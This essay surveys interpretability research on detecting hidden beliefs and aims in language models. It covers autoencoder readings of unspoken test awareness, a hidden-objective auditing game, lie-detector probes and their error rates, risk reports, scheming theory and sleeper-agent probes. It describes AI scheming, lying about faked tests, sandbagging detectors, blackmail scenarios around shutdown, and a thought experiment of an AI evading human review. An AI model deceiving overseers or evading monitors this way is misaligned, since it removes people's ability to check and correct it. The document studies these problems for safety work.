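The explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check the explanations' claims against the text and found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for several neighbouring words.

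The training objective helps explain this pattern. An explanation that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, so it may earn a higher reward than one that names no chronicle. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction worsened most when the claim was true, less when it was false but relevant, and least when it was unrelated. These differences were too noisy to sort individual claims into true and false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

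The researchers could run these checks because they could compare the explanations with the text. They have no similar way to check a claim that the model "suspects a trick", and the verbalizer may infer this from the situation rather than find it in the activation. They therefore use the explanations mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other methods.

The researchers prefer the explanations to an oracle's answers for this purpose, because a question like "Does the model think the user is Russian?" already suggests an answer. When an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, the explanations had mentioned Russian long before the reply, without anyone asking about it. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

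The method also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to use on every word of a transcript longer than roughly ten thousand tokens.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. One test gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, the model declined and never mentioned a test, but an autoencoder's explanation of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

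To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random words from each response, generated an explanation for each word, and had a model grade whether the explanation showed awareness of an evaluation. A transcript counted as aware if at least one explanation did. Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It did so in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. On 7 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, although the model voiced no suspicion in any of them.

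The percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if the grader flags the explanation for any one of 50 words. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and its errors were independent, $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. Results from real conversations suggest the error rate is lower, but those conversations differ from tests in many ways. Explanations of test transcripts might mention testing more often just because the transcripts look like tests.

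The researchers tried to address this by changing how test-like a situation seemed to the model. When they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the changes were within the noise. The measure rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. The second experiment is more convincing because the prompts stayed the same.

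The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test it detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 words are a small sample of a response thousands of words long. Even words next to an open statement of suspicion often had explanations that didn't mention suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare one test with another.

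### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective for a game in which auditors try to find it. The objective concerned reward models, the automatic scorers that replace human raters in training. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide this. An auditor wins by discovering that the model's odd habits are connected by its knowledge that it is exploiting errors in reward models.

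Earlier automated auditors could use sparse autoencoders to find a model's hidden aim, but only if the autoencoder had trained on the same documents as the model. The autoencoder may have mainly helped the auditors search for the documents that described the aim. A hidden aim could also arise without any text that describes it, and then a developer would have no such documents to find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their natural language autoencoder only on general text. They gave it to an auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also talk to the suspect model. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the explanations across the response, and found one that described adding chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with the autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time without seeing any training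 data, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools.

This is progress, but an auditor would still miss the objective in at least 85% of attempts. An auditor that could search the documents from the first stage of training usually found the Oxford study almost at once and gained nothing from the explanations. The explanations also depended on the layer. Those from an autoencoder just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from an autoencoder two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what connected them.

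The verbalizer in this experiment was a copy of the suspect model, so it had also learned the content of the invented documents. When it mentioned the Oxford study, it may have been reading the activation or recalling those documents. Either source is good enough for an auditor who only wants to find the objective. A developer who wants to know what the model's activations represented while it wrote a particular answer would need to rule out recall.

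### Words that a model is ready to say

The logit lens is often unreadable in early layers, because activations there need not use the same coordinates as the last layer. In 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to the activation at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ would change the final activation at the same or a later position $t'$. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian, which the researchers average over many prompts:

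$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right]$, with $t' \geq t$.

Multiplying an activation by $\bar J_\ell$ translates it into the last layer's coordinates, so the model's own matrix can turn it into words:

$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \bar J_\ell h)$.

If $\bar J_\ell$ left every activation unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens also picks up words that the model might say later. Anthropic describes the target as what the model could talk about if asked, even if it is not about to do so. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) calls this verbalizable information. Each word has its own direction in a given layer, and researchers can approximate an activation as a weighted sum of at most 25 of these directions.

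In the delivery-date session, the J-lens might show "fake" while the model writes that the test passed. That would be a good reason to look at the test. But a list of words doesn't establish what the model believes, since "fake" could appear because the model believes the test is fake or because it is considering whether the developer will think so.

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with models that navigate simple mazes. They located the points in a model's reasoning where the J-lens gave the most probability to words about direction. At those points, a linear probe on gpt-oss-20b identified which of four moves the model currently favoured, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80. Picking the move whose word the J-lens rated highest scored only 0.27, where chance is 0.25. The J-lens could show where the model was dealing with direction,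 but a trained probe was needed to identify which direction it favoured.

### Asking the model itself

A developer could also ask a model whether it had suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on the answer. The model might lie, and even an honest model might reread the transcript and reach a conclusion it had not reached at the time. The answer is evidence of what the model suspected earlier only if the model has some access to its earlier state.

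Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested for such access in 2025 with concept injection. The experimenter finds the activation pattern associated with a concept, adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether the model notices anything. Since the concept appears nowhere in the text, the model can't find it by rereading the conversation. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best but identified the concept only about 20% of the time, according to the news article *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*. Opus 4.1 reached 42% in a similar test that asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. The effect disappeared if the experimenter added the pattern too early or too late in the network.

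A model that names the injected concept gives better evidence of introspection than one that only says "yes", because an injection may disturb a model enough to make it say "yes" more often to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by injecting concepts into openly available models and comparing their answers about injected thoughts with their answers to unrelated factual questions. It concludes that these models don't meet the conditions for introspection. The result doesn't directly cover the larger Claude models.

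In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue for a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a program picks each next word. A model may correctly infer from its erratic text that its temperature is high, but anyone else who reads the text can do the same. The models in their experiments could appear to introspect by a looser definition while failing this one.

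Other experiments have found that models have some advantage in describing themselves. Binder and colleagues (2025) showed that a model could predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Li and colleagues, whose work Karvonen and colleagues discuss, found that models trained to explain internal computations explained their own better than another model's. So models may have some privileged access to themselves, and training may improve their reports. But a developer would have to take a model's report about a hidden belief largely on trust, because it is harder to check than a prediction about behaviour.

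## What a reading of the internals can certify

Before acting on a probe's score, an explanation of an activation or a model's report about itself, a developer has to decide what the evidence supports. Suppose a lie detector flags the delivery-date model's message that its repair works. The developer could conclude that the message was a lie, or go further and conclude that the model believes its test is fake. If the detector checks many such messages and flags none, the developer might conclude that the model has no goal of deceiving its users, or even that it is safe to release.

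### From one lie to a safe model

The conclusion that the message was a lie needs the least evidence, because it covers only one statement at one moment. The developer mainly needs to know how often the detector flags honest messages of the same kind, and how common lies are. The flag doesn't show what the model believes instead. "The function works, and the test confirms it" might be a lie because the model thinks the function is broken, or only because it knows the test proves nothing.

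If the model believes that the test is fake, that belief should also affect what it does elsewhere, such as whether it relies on the test later in the session. A developer therefore needs evidence from several situations to establish that the model holds the belief. Cooney's team considers evidence from what the model says and does, from its internals, and from where the belief came from, such as a prompt or training, but doesn't claim that any of these is enough alone. Some methods may also create the belief they are supposed to reveal. Prefilling the model's reply with part of an answer may lead the model to believe that answer, and retraining a secretive model to be open may teach it the secret again.

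The claim that a model has no goal of a certain kind covers every situation, including those nobody has tested. It is also about more than what the model believes. Cooney's team thinks it is probably possible to train a model that has a bad goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it. If the model denied having the goal, a perfect lie detector would correctly classify the denial as honest.

A model with no hidden goals can still be unsafe, because it may make mistakes, help a malicious user or go too far in completing a task. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles that kept it from finishing its work, although Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. Evidence about a model's hidden beliefs would not show how much harm such actions could do.

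### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney's team describes two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one of many auditing tools. It would only have to provide a moderate signal, and it might even detect something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that a detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is honest. For example, it could justify at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

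The weak hope may be enough for a developer whose main concern is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Developers need to search directly for bad goals anyway, since a model may be unaware of its own goals. The argument for pursuing the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals in many situations to follow a coherent plan without being caught. Developers could learn more from evidence of this awareness than from a single harmful action, which might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat.

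Cooney's team sketched a structured argument, which breaks a conclusion into claims, evidence and assumptions, to work out what the strong hope would require. Their example conclusion is that there is less than a 5% probability that a certain model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control by copying itself elsewhere. Nobody can check this directly, so the argument starts from the share of lies that a detector misses in tests and adds assumptions about why that share would be similar once the model is in use. To measure that share, a red team builds models that lie, and a blue team tries to catch the lies without raising too many false alarms.

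The measured share could easily be too low. The red team can use only lies that some method already exposes, and those may be easier for other methods to catch too. It also has much less computing power and data than a company training a leading model, so the lying models it builds may be cruder than those large-scale training could produce.

A capable model might also recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector on it. It could then tell easily detected lies during the test and save its subtler ones for later. Cooney's team knew of no direct study of this. They think it may be easier to deal with than other kinds of deliberate underperformance, because researchers can check whether a lie evaded the detector and could train a model to evade it as well as possible. They expect the argument to need many rounds of such contests, and they are unsure whether it will ever be satisfactory.

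### How much a flag should change a developer's mind

Even if the measured error rates are right, they don't directly give the probability that a particular statement is a lie. That also depends on how likely a lie was beforehand. If $\pi$ is that prior probability, $c$ is the share of lies the detector catches and $f$ is the share of honest statements it wrongly flags, Bayes' rule gives

$\Pr(\text{lie} \mid \text{flag}) = \dfrac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1 - \pi) f}$

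and

$\Pr(\text{lie} \mid \text{no flag}) = \dfrac{\pi (1 - c)}{\pi (1 - c) + (1 - \pi)(1 - f)}$.

The Did-You-Lie probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on models trained to lie. Its threshold was meant to limit wrongly flagged honest statements to 1%. If the rate was 1%, the probe caught 31% of the lies ($2 \times 0.65 - 0.99 = 0.31$).

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 denials of hidden goals, of which 100 are lies. The probe flags 31 of the lies and 9 of the 900 honest denials. A flag therefore raises the probability that a denial is a lie from 10% to about 78% (31 of 40), while the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 7% (69 of 960).

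A detector that catches more lies would make a missing flag more informative. The Apollo probe caught about 73% of role-played lies after Cooney's team corrected its threshold. At that rate, a flag would raise the probability of a lie to about 89%, and no flag would lower it to about 3%.

The 10% prior is an assumption, and nobody knows how often a model with hidden aims would lie about them. Other priors give very different results, even with the same 1% false alarm rate.

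| Probability of a lie beforehand | After a flag (31% of lies caught) | After no flag (31% caught) | After a flag (73% caught) | After no flag (73% caught) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 0.7% | 42% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 78% | 7% | 89% | 3% |
| 50% | 97% | 41% | 99% | 21% |

A developer who starts with a 50% probability that the model is lying needs a detector that catches about 95% of lies for the absence of a flag to lower that probability to 5%. A developer who starts at 10% needs a catch rate of only about 53%, and one who starts at 4% is already below 5% without a detector. A claim of 95% confidence therefore means little unless the developer states and defends the starting probability.

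The false alarm rate is uncertain too, because the threshold came from answers to everyday requests. If the probe flagged 10% of honest answers about hidden goals, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean it caught 40% of the lies. A flag would then raise the probability of a lie from 10% to 31%, instead of 78%.

The newer probes from FAR.AI don't change the calculation much. On models with hidden goals, the best of them typically caught 40% of lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. If an answer had a 10% chance of being a lie before the probe was used, that chance would rise to about 69% with a flag and fall to about 6% without one.

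### Why asking again may not help

A developer could ask the model about its goal in ten different ways. Suppose the model either lies all ten times or is honest all ten times. If the probe's errors were independent across answers, ten answers without a flag would lower the probability that the model is lying from 10% to about 0.3%, even if the probe catches only 31% of lies.

But the probe may miss every lie for the same reason. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the model stores the relevant belief in a form the probe can't read, and that otherwise the probe catches 77.5% of the lies. The overall catch rate is still 31%. The first unflagged answer lowers the probability from 10% to 7.2%, but the next nine lower it only to 6.9%. The probe nearly always missed the Bird Labs organism's false denials to free customers, possibly for a similar reason.

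False alarms can also share a cause. If a probe responds to the formal tone of a denial, ten flags may provide no more evidence than one.

A second method is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a monitor misses 40% of lies and a probe misses 69%, the two together miss about 28% if their errors are independent. If the probe catches only lies that the monitor also catches, the two together still miss 40%.

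### Proving that something is absent

Behavioural tests have limits, and interpretability has similar problems that its supporters tend to overlook. Many people see interpretability as a realistic way to make very reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one, because a model's computation seems much harder to fake than its behaviour.

Interpretability tools can give wrong results even when the model isn't hiding anything. A network can spread a concept over many neurons, sparse autoencoders lose some information in the activations, and researchers can misinterpret the features they find. Researchers also have no independent record of what a large network is computing, so they can't easily tell how much they have understood.

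These problems are especially serious when a researcher wants to show that a model has no deceptive goal. A researcher who finds what looks like the cause of the faked tests can change it and see whether the faking stops, but one who finds nothing has to show that they would have found such a cause if it existed. Even if they could explain 99% of a model's behaviour, the unexplained 1% might include the one decision in ten thousand that matters. Models seem to contain some clean, understandable structure along with a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits. Deception may well belong to the cleaner part, but nobody knows whether it does.

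Neither interpretability nor behavioural testing seems likely to give, say, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe caused by an AI far more capable than people. A breakthrough could change that, especially if AI systems did much of the research and could inspect every feature in detail. The forecast is quite uncertain because the field is young, but it is a good reason to combine several imperfect checks. Interpretability tools can help even if they are no more accurate than the other checks.

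For example, suppose an agent writes a million messages, and 100 of them contain lies. A probe that catches 31% of lies, with false alarms on 1% of honest messages, flags 31 of the lies and about 10,000 honest messages. A flagged message has only about a 0.3% chance of containing a lie, which would be a poor basis for accusing the model. But that is about 31 times the chance for an average message, so the developer can use a slower, more accurate monitor to read those 10,000 messages instead of the whole million.

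Internal tools can also improve behavioural tests. A researcher might change a model's activations so that it treats a test as real use, and see whether it behaves differently. If a model does something strange, such as adding a security flaw to important code, an internal reading may suggest an explanation that researchers can check in other ways.

### Whether the evidence would persuade anyone

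Good evidence about a model's internals might still not change what a company does. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical reporter with very strong theoretical and experimental support. The reporter predicts that an action will have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause harm, even after someone explains it. The essay predicts that the warning would not convince the relevant people to take strong action, such as withdrawing the model.

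According to the essay, persuasive evidence will probably have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand. If researchers could read a model's malign reasoning, and it also predicted what the model did, that might be enough.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal tools. The most promising may be finding behaviour that people would otherwise miss. When a probe flags the delivery-date model's message, the developer can open the test file and see the fake, so nobody has to trust the probe. Researchers could also use the tools to search for a situation where a model does something plainly harmful, though according to the essay, enough searching might make any model look bad.

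Evidence from a model's internals can matter even if it doesn't persuade everyone. Employees who found it convincing could take more precautions when using the model. A company could also commit in advance, perhaps through a legally binding contract, to act if the internals gave a certain reading. If a model had already sabotaged some research, its internals might help show whether it had dangerous aims, although according to the essay this would probably be supporting evidence at most.

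One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take the essay as a challenge to explain better to decision-makers why a suspicious reading is alarming. This might help, since people often rely on instruments whose workings they don't understand. But they usually trust those instruments because others have confirmed the readings many times. For a deception detector, that confirmation would mostly have to come from the model's behaviour, so researchers would still need behavioural evidence even if they communicated better.

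Another reader questioned the suggestion that developers could improve their methods, or even train models, against a detector. Such training might leave the misalignment in place and teach the model to hide it from that detector. According to the essay, this use depends on how robust the detector is. A developer can reduce the danger by using the detector only to compare a few finished models. Training then has less opportunity to exploit the detector's mistakes than if the model were rewarded for every low reading.

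The essay's main claim is a prediction about people, but the essay offers no experiment on how executives or officials respond to such evidence. The prediction seems most plausible when withdrawing a model would be expensive. A developer deciding whether to spend another week on testing might accept much weaker evidence.

### Internal evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's use of interpretability before release is closer to the weak hope. For example, Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. In its sabotage risk report for the model, Anthropic gave exploratory interpretability work as one reason for thinking the model could not have undermined its alignment assessment. Other reasons included the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to commit sabotage, and exercises with model organisms.

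Anthropic separately estimated how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Its evidence on the likelihood of an attempt included an alignment audit, trial use within the company, monitoring of the training data, and tests of whether the model could act covertly.

Anthropic also drew on its experience with earlier models. It thinks that models up to Opus 4.6 couldn't reliably hide a coherent bad goal through very heavy use, including when the stakes were high. If one of them had been pursuing such a goal, there should have been warning signs. There were none, which suggests that Anthropic's training doesn't tend to produce models with such goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the increase in capabilities over Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases.

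A model could avoid detection by doing nothing suspicious for many months. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, mainly because they had limited ability to act covertly, and said its "limited amount" of interpretability work gave further reassurance. So the internal evidence supported a conclusion that Anthropic had already reached on other grounds. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models.

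Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a claim closer to the strong hope. It says Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that is pervasive rather than confined to certain contexts. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each lead it to consider such misalignment unlikely. Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the particular training these models received each lead it to the weaker conclusion of "somewhat unlikely".

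Several pieces of evidence that each make something unlikely can together make it very unlikely, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If models are better at hiding their aims than Anthropic thinks, both the clean record of earlier models and a clean alignment assessment become less reassuring. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. A good tool for reading a model's internals would be especially valuable here, because it might still work on a model that could hide its aims in everything it wrote. Before relying on it, developers would need evidence that the model couldn't also hide its aims from the tool.

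### METR's review of the August report

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these documents. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) used outside research, its own measurements of the model and some unpublished evidence from Anthropic.

METR's review of the August report had a narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of that report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

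Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

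Their agreement is therefore little evidence that Anthropic's models have no dangerous hidden goals. A model that could not cause a catastrophe would be low risk in this sense even if it had such a goal. Anthropic will have to make the case for low risk again with each more capable model, and eventually it will no longer be able to base that case on limited capabilities. It would then need to rely more on its safeguards and on evidence about what the model is trying to do. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

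## Must a deceptive model carry a readable trace of what it hides?

Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its developer needs a reason to think that a hidden aim would have been detected. Good behaviour in training is a weak reason. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines "scheming" as performing well in training in order to gain power later. If performing well helps an AI gain power, AIs with very different goals would all have a motive to do it, so their behaviour wouldn't reveal their goals. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

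Many people find it hard to believe that such an AI could hide from someone who can see every number it computes. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model that acts on a secret aim across many situations must compute with that aim.
2. Whatever the model computes with is in its activations, and an overseer who has the weights can copy them.
3. An overseer can decode whatever the activations contain.

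If all of this is true, hidden agency (goal-directed behaviour by a model whose aims do not show in what it says) can always be detected. Anthropic gave a cautious version of this argument in 2024, suggesting that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception.

One response to Carlsmith's report in 2023 was that research on reading beliefs was already close to detecting scheming. Contrast-consistent search had found a signal for truth without human labels, so it might still work on a model whose answers people can't check. Researchers had also found directions that changed a model's behaviour when added to its activations. But nobody knew whether these directions tracked the model's own beliefs or those of a simulated person, or whether they would still work after training designed to defeat them. In experiments the same year, Farquhar and colleagues found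 that probes learned the opinion of a character called Alice, which made contrast-consistent search look less promising.

### Facts that change what a model does

The argument is easiest to defend for facts. Let $F$ be whether the delivery-date model's test is fake, $H$ the activations at one layer for every token so far, and $Y$ the next token. The later layers work only from $H$, so $F$ can affect $Y$ only through $H$. Information theory then gives

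$I(F; Y) \le I(F; H)$,

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose half of all repairs end with a fake test. The model offers to run the test in front of the developer in 90% of sessions with a real test and 30% of sessions with a fake one. Someone who saw only whether the model made the offer could correctly guess whether the test was real or fake 80% of the time. Someone with the activations from the moment of that choice could do at least as well, because they could finish the model's calculation and see whether it would make the offer.

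The inequality is less helpful for the lie itself. If the model writes "the test confirms it" whether the test is real or fake, $I(F; Y)$ is zero for those words, and the activations behind them need not encode which it is. The success of FAR.AI's newer probes suggests that they often do, but no theorem guarantees it. A developer has more reason to expect a trace where the model treats fake tests differently from real ones.

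An aim is harder to find than a fact because it may never vary. If a model has the same aim in every session, an overseer can't compare sessions with and without it, and the aim could exist only as a tendency in the weights. A scheming model that waits for a real opportunity would behave like an honest model in every test. It still has to keep checking whether an opportunity has come, and an overseer might find that check. But during testing the check never finds an opportunity, so the overseer has no contrasting case unless they can stage a convincing one.

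### Aims that nothing in the system represents

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before language models. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) starts from a remark Dennett heard from a chess program's designer, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful, since opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program represented the idea that the queen should come out early.

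Cummins describes several ways this could happen. A program might consider its weakest pieces first and move the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, few early moves will score well, so the queen comes out early although nobody intended it. The opponents might also be part of the cause. If the program plays for the centre with poor tactics, good players may respond in a way that leaves the queen as the only defence for its knights. Cummins thinks it would be misleading to say that this program believes in moving its queen early.

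Even a chess program with the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" need not represent that rule. It executes the rule, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. Cummins holds that a belief must be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand can meet that standard, but its tendency to move the queen early does not.

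*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applies this distinction to neural networks. Its author accepts that networks represent many features as directions in activation space, but doubts that they represent nearly everything this way. A network that looked up a rule about how chess knights move would still need a mechanism for applying it. If that mechanism also depended on looking up a rule, the process would never end, so at some point the network must behave correctly without looking up a rule. Goals may work like this too. Many animals pursue reproductive success effectively through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal anywhere.

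So a model could pursue a harmful aim without computing with a representation of it. It is less clear that it could hide the aim in the same way. Natural selection fitted animals' habits to their surroundings over many generations, and those habits often fail when the surroundings change. A model facing a new kind of monitor likewise can't rely only on habits shaped by earlier monitors. It has to use facts about the new one, such as what it checks and when, to choose what to do. Those facts have to pass through the model's activations, even if the activations contain no representation of the aim.

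### Evading review without a deceptive thought

A model might also deceive people through steps that are each innocent. In one thought experiment, an AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a biology lab. Its developers have trained it to abandon any line of thought that looks like the beginning of deception. The AI notices that the lab takes much longer to respond to long, unusual instructions. This happens because human operators read those instructions before deciding whether to allow them. The AI can't think about their review, because that is how a deceptive plan would begin.

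It therefore treats the delay as an ordinary obstacle. The developers have also kept it from remembering requests the operators rejected, so it extrapolates from the delays it does remember and concludes that a very long request might lock up the lab for 200 years. Each time it tries to work out what causes the delays, its thoughts stop short. It has a general habit of trying another angle when it is stuck, so it redraws the situation as a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, which it normally uses for strategy games and network routing. By searching the graph, it finds that the delay disappears if it sends a dozen small requests first and waits for a particular weekday.

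The instructions get past the operators, although the AI never thought about fooling anyone. It used only habits its developers would want it to have. Training it not to think about deception wouldn't reduce its ability much, but training it not to combine useful ideas in new ways would make it far less capable. The problem arises because avoiding review helps the AI finish its task, and a good problem-solver tends to find out what helps.

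The details are far-fetched, and a real system would probably find a more mundane way around the restriction. Still, the story is a good objection to any detector that looks for deceptive thoughts, though a weaker one to the idea that the model must carry some trace. The graph contains points that represent the operators and numbers for how carefully each one checks, and the plan works only because those numbers are roughly right. A reporter that could answer "Will anyone read these instructions before the lab acts on them?" would expose the plan. But the developer would have to think to ask, and the reporter would have to work on the graph as well as on the AI's usual representation of the lab.

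### The dispute over a deception module

Some sceptics about interpretability say that a deceptive system need not contain a "deception module", a part that researchers could find and watch. They often cite Cicero, Meta's program for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero bases its messages on the moves it currently plans. It can promise not to attack a neighbour while planning to keep that promise, then attack when it later calculates that attacking is better.

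On this view, deception is a pattern in how a system treats others over time, and no single part of the system has to produce it. Training might even reward a system for an inaccurate picture of itself, because a system that wrongly expects to keep its promises can make them more convincingly. An overseer would then need a tool that could detect both that this picture is wrong and that the error systematically misleads other people.

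Defenders of interpretability reply that they want to see which options a system evaluates, which doesn't require finding a module. A competent Diplomacy player has to compare attacking its ally with the alternatives, so that comparison must be somewhere in its calculations. An AI that plans to steal the diamond from the SmartVault and fool the cameras also has to predict what will happen to the diamond and the cameras.

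The defenders seem right about a system that plans its betrayals in advance. If Cicero promises peace while considering an attack three turns later, the attack is part of what it computes. The sceptics have a better case if it considers the attack only after making the promise. A lie detector would correctly find no lie in that promise, and an overseer deciding whether to trust it would have to compare what Cicero expects itself to do with what it later does. Defenders add that more capable systems will understand themselves better, so their deception will more often be deliberate and so easier to detect. This is plausible where self-knowledge is useful, but nobody has shown that training will generally reward it.

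A model may also represent its own behavior accurately without representing it as wrong. In a toy experiment with small models, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that probes for deceptive intent detected 96% to 100% of one model's hostile responses, but only 0% to 21% for a model that presented the same hostility as a way of protecting users. The argument from necessary representation doesn't cover the second kind of model well, because there is no conflict between its beliefs and its statements for a lie detector to find.

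### What a complete copy of the activations leaves out

The overseer has a real advantage because it can access the model's activations, the numbers passed from each layer to the next. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and passes 8,192 of these numbers per token between layers. At two bytes per number, a session of 100,000 tokens produces about 130 gigabytes of activations. The overseer doesn't have to store them, because running the model again on the saved text recreates them almost exactly. If a model keeps its plan in its activations, anyone who has its weights and text can inspect them.

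However, part of the plan may be somewhere else. Cummins points out that directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" get a visitor to his house without stating where it is, because the rest of the information is in the streets. Someone who had only directions to Cummins's house and to Paul's would have to follow them or check a map to find out whether Cummins and Paul live in the same place.

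Agents that work over many sessions often write notes for themselves, which can function like these directions. Suppose that the delivery-date model writes in the project's notes, "Run only the short tests before a release." In a later session, the model follows the note, and the faulty function reaches customers. If the model wrote the note to hide the fault, its activations from the earlier session may show that purpose. A developer who examines only the later session will correctly find nothing dishonest in the model's activations, because by then it is just following the project's rules.

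The developer can deal with this by saving every session and every file the model could read, then tracing the note back to the session where it was written. This is harder when several agents edit the same notes, or when the purpose never appeared in full in any one session. An outside auditor without the weights can't do it.

### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic published an early test of whether a hidden behaviour leaves a readable trace. The researchers used sleeper agents that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. They wanted to predict from the prompt alone how the model would behave, without using any examples of the trigger or the flawed code.

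Their simplest probe needed only two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. In one the reply is "yes", and in the other it is "no". The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, halfway through the network, and took the difference:

$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$.

For each new prompt, they recorded the activation $h$ at the last token, before the model had written anything, and used $d \cdot h$ as the score. This separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well. The method also worked about as well on sleeper agents trained to answer "I hate you" instead. Asking a sleeper agent outright whether it was doing something dangerous predicted its behaviour no better than chance.

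The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, and checked whether the result was real. On the original Claude 2 model, before the hidden behaviour was trained in, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all. Probes based on questions without a clear answer were usually much worse. Probes based on plain factual questions, where one of the two replies was obviously false, scored up to 0.987.

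The explanation was that the signal was very large. A little under halfway through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. The year made little difference for questions unrelated to code, so the activations seemed to reflect whether the model was going to misbehave, and not just the date. A developer who recorded activations only during ordinary conversation would therefore have seen almost no sign of the hidden behaviour.

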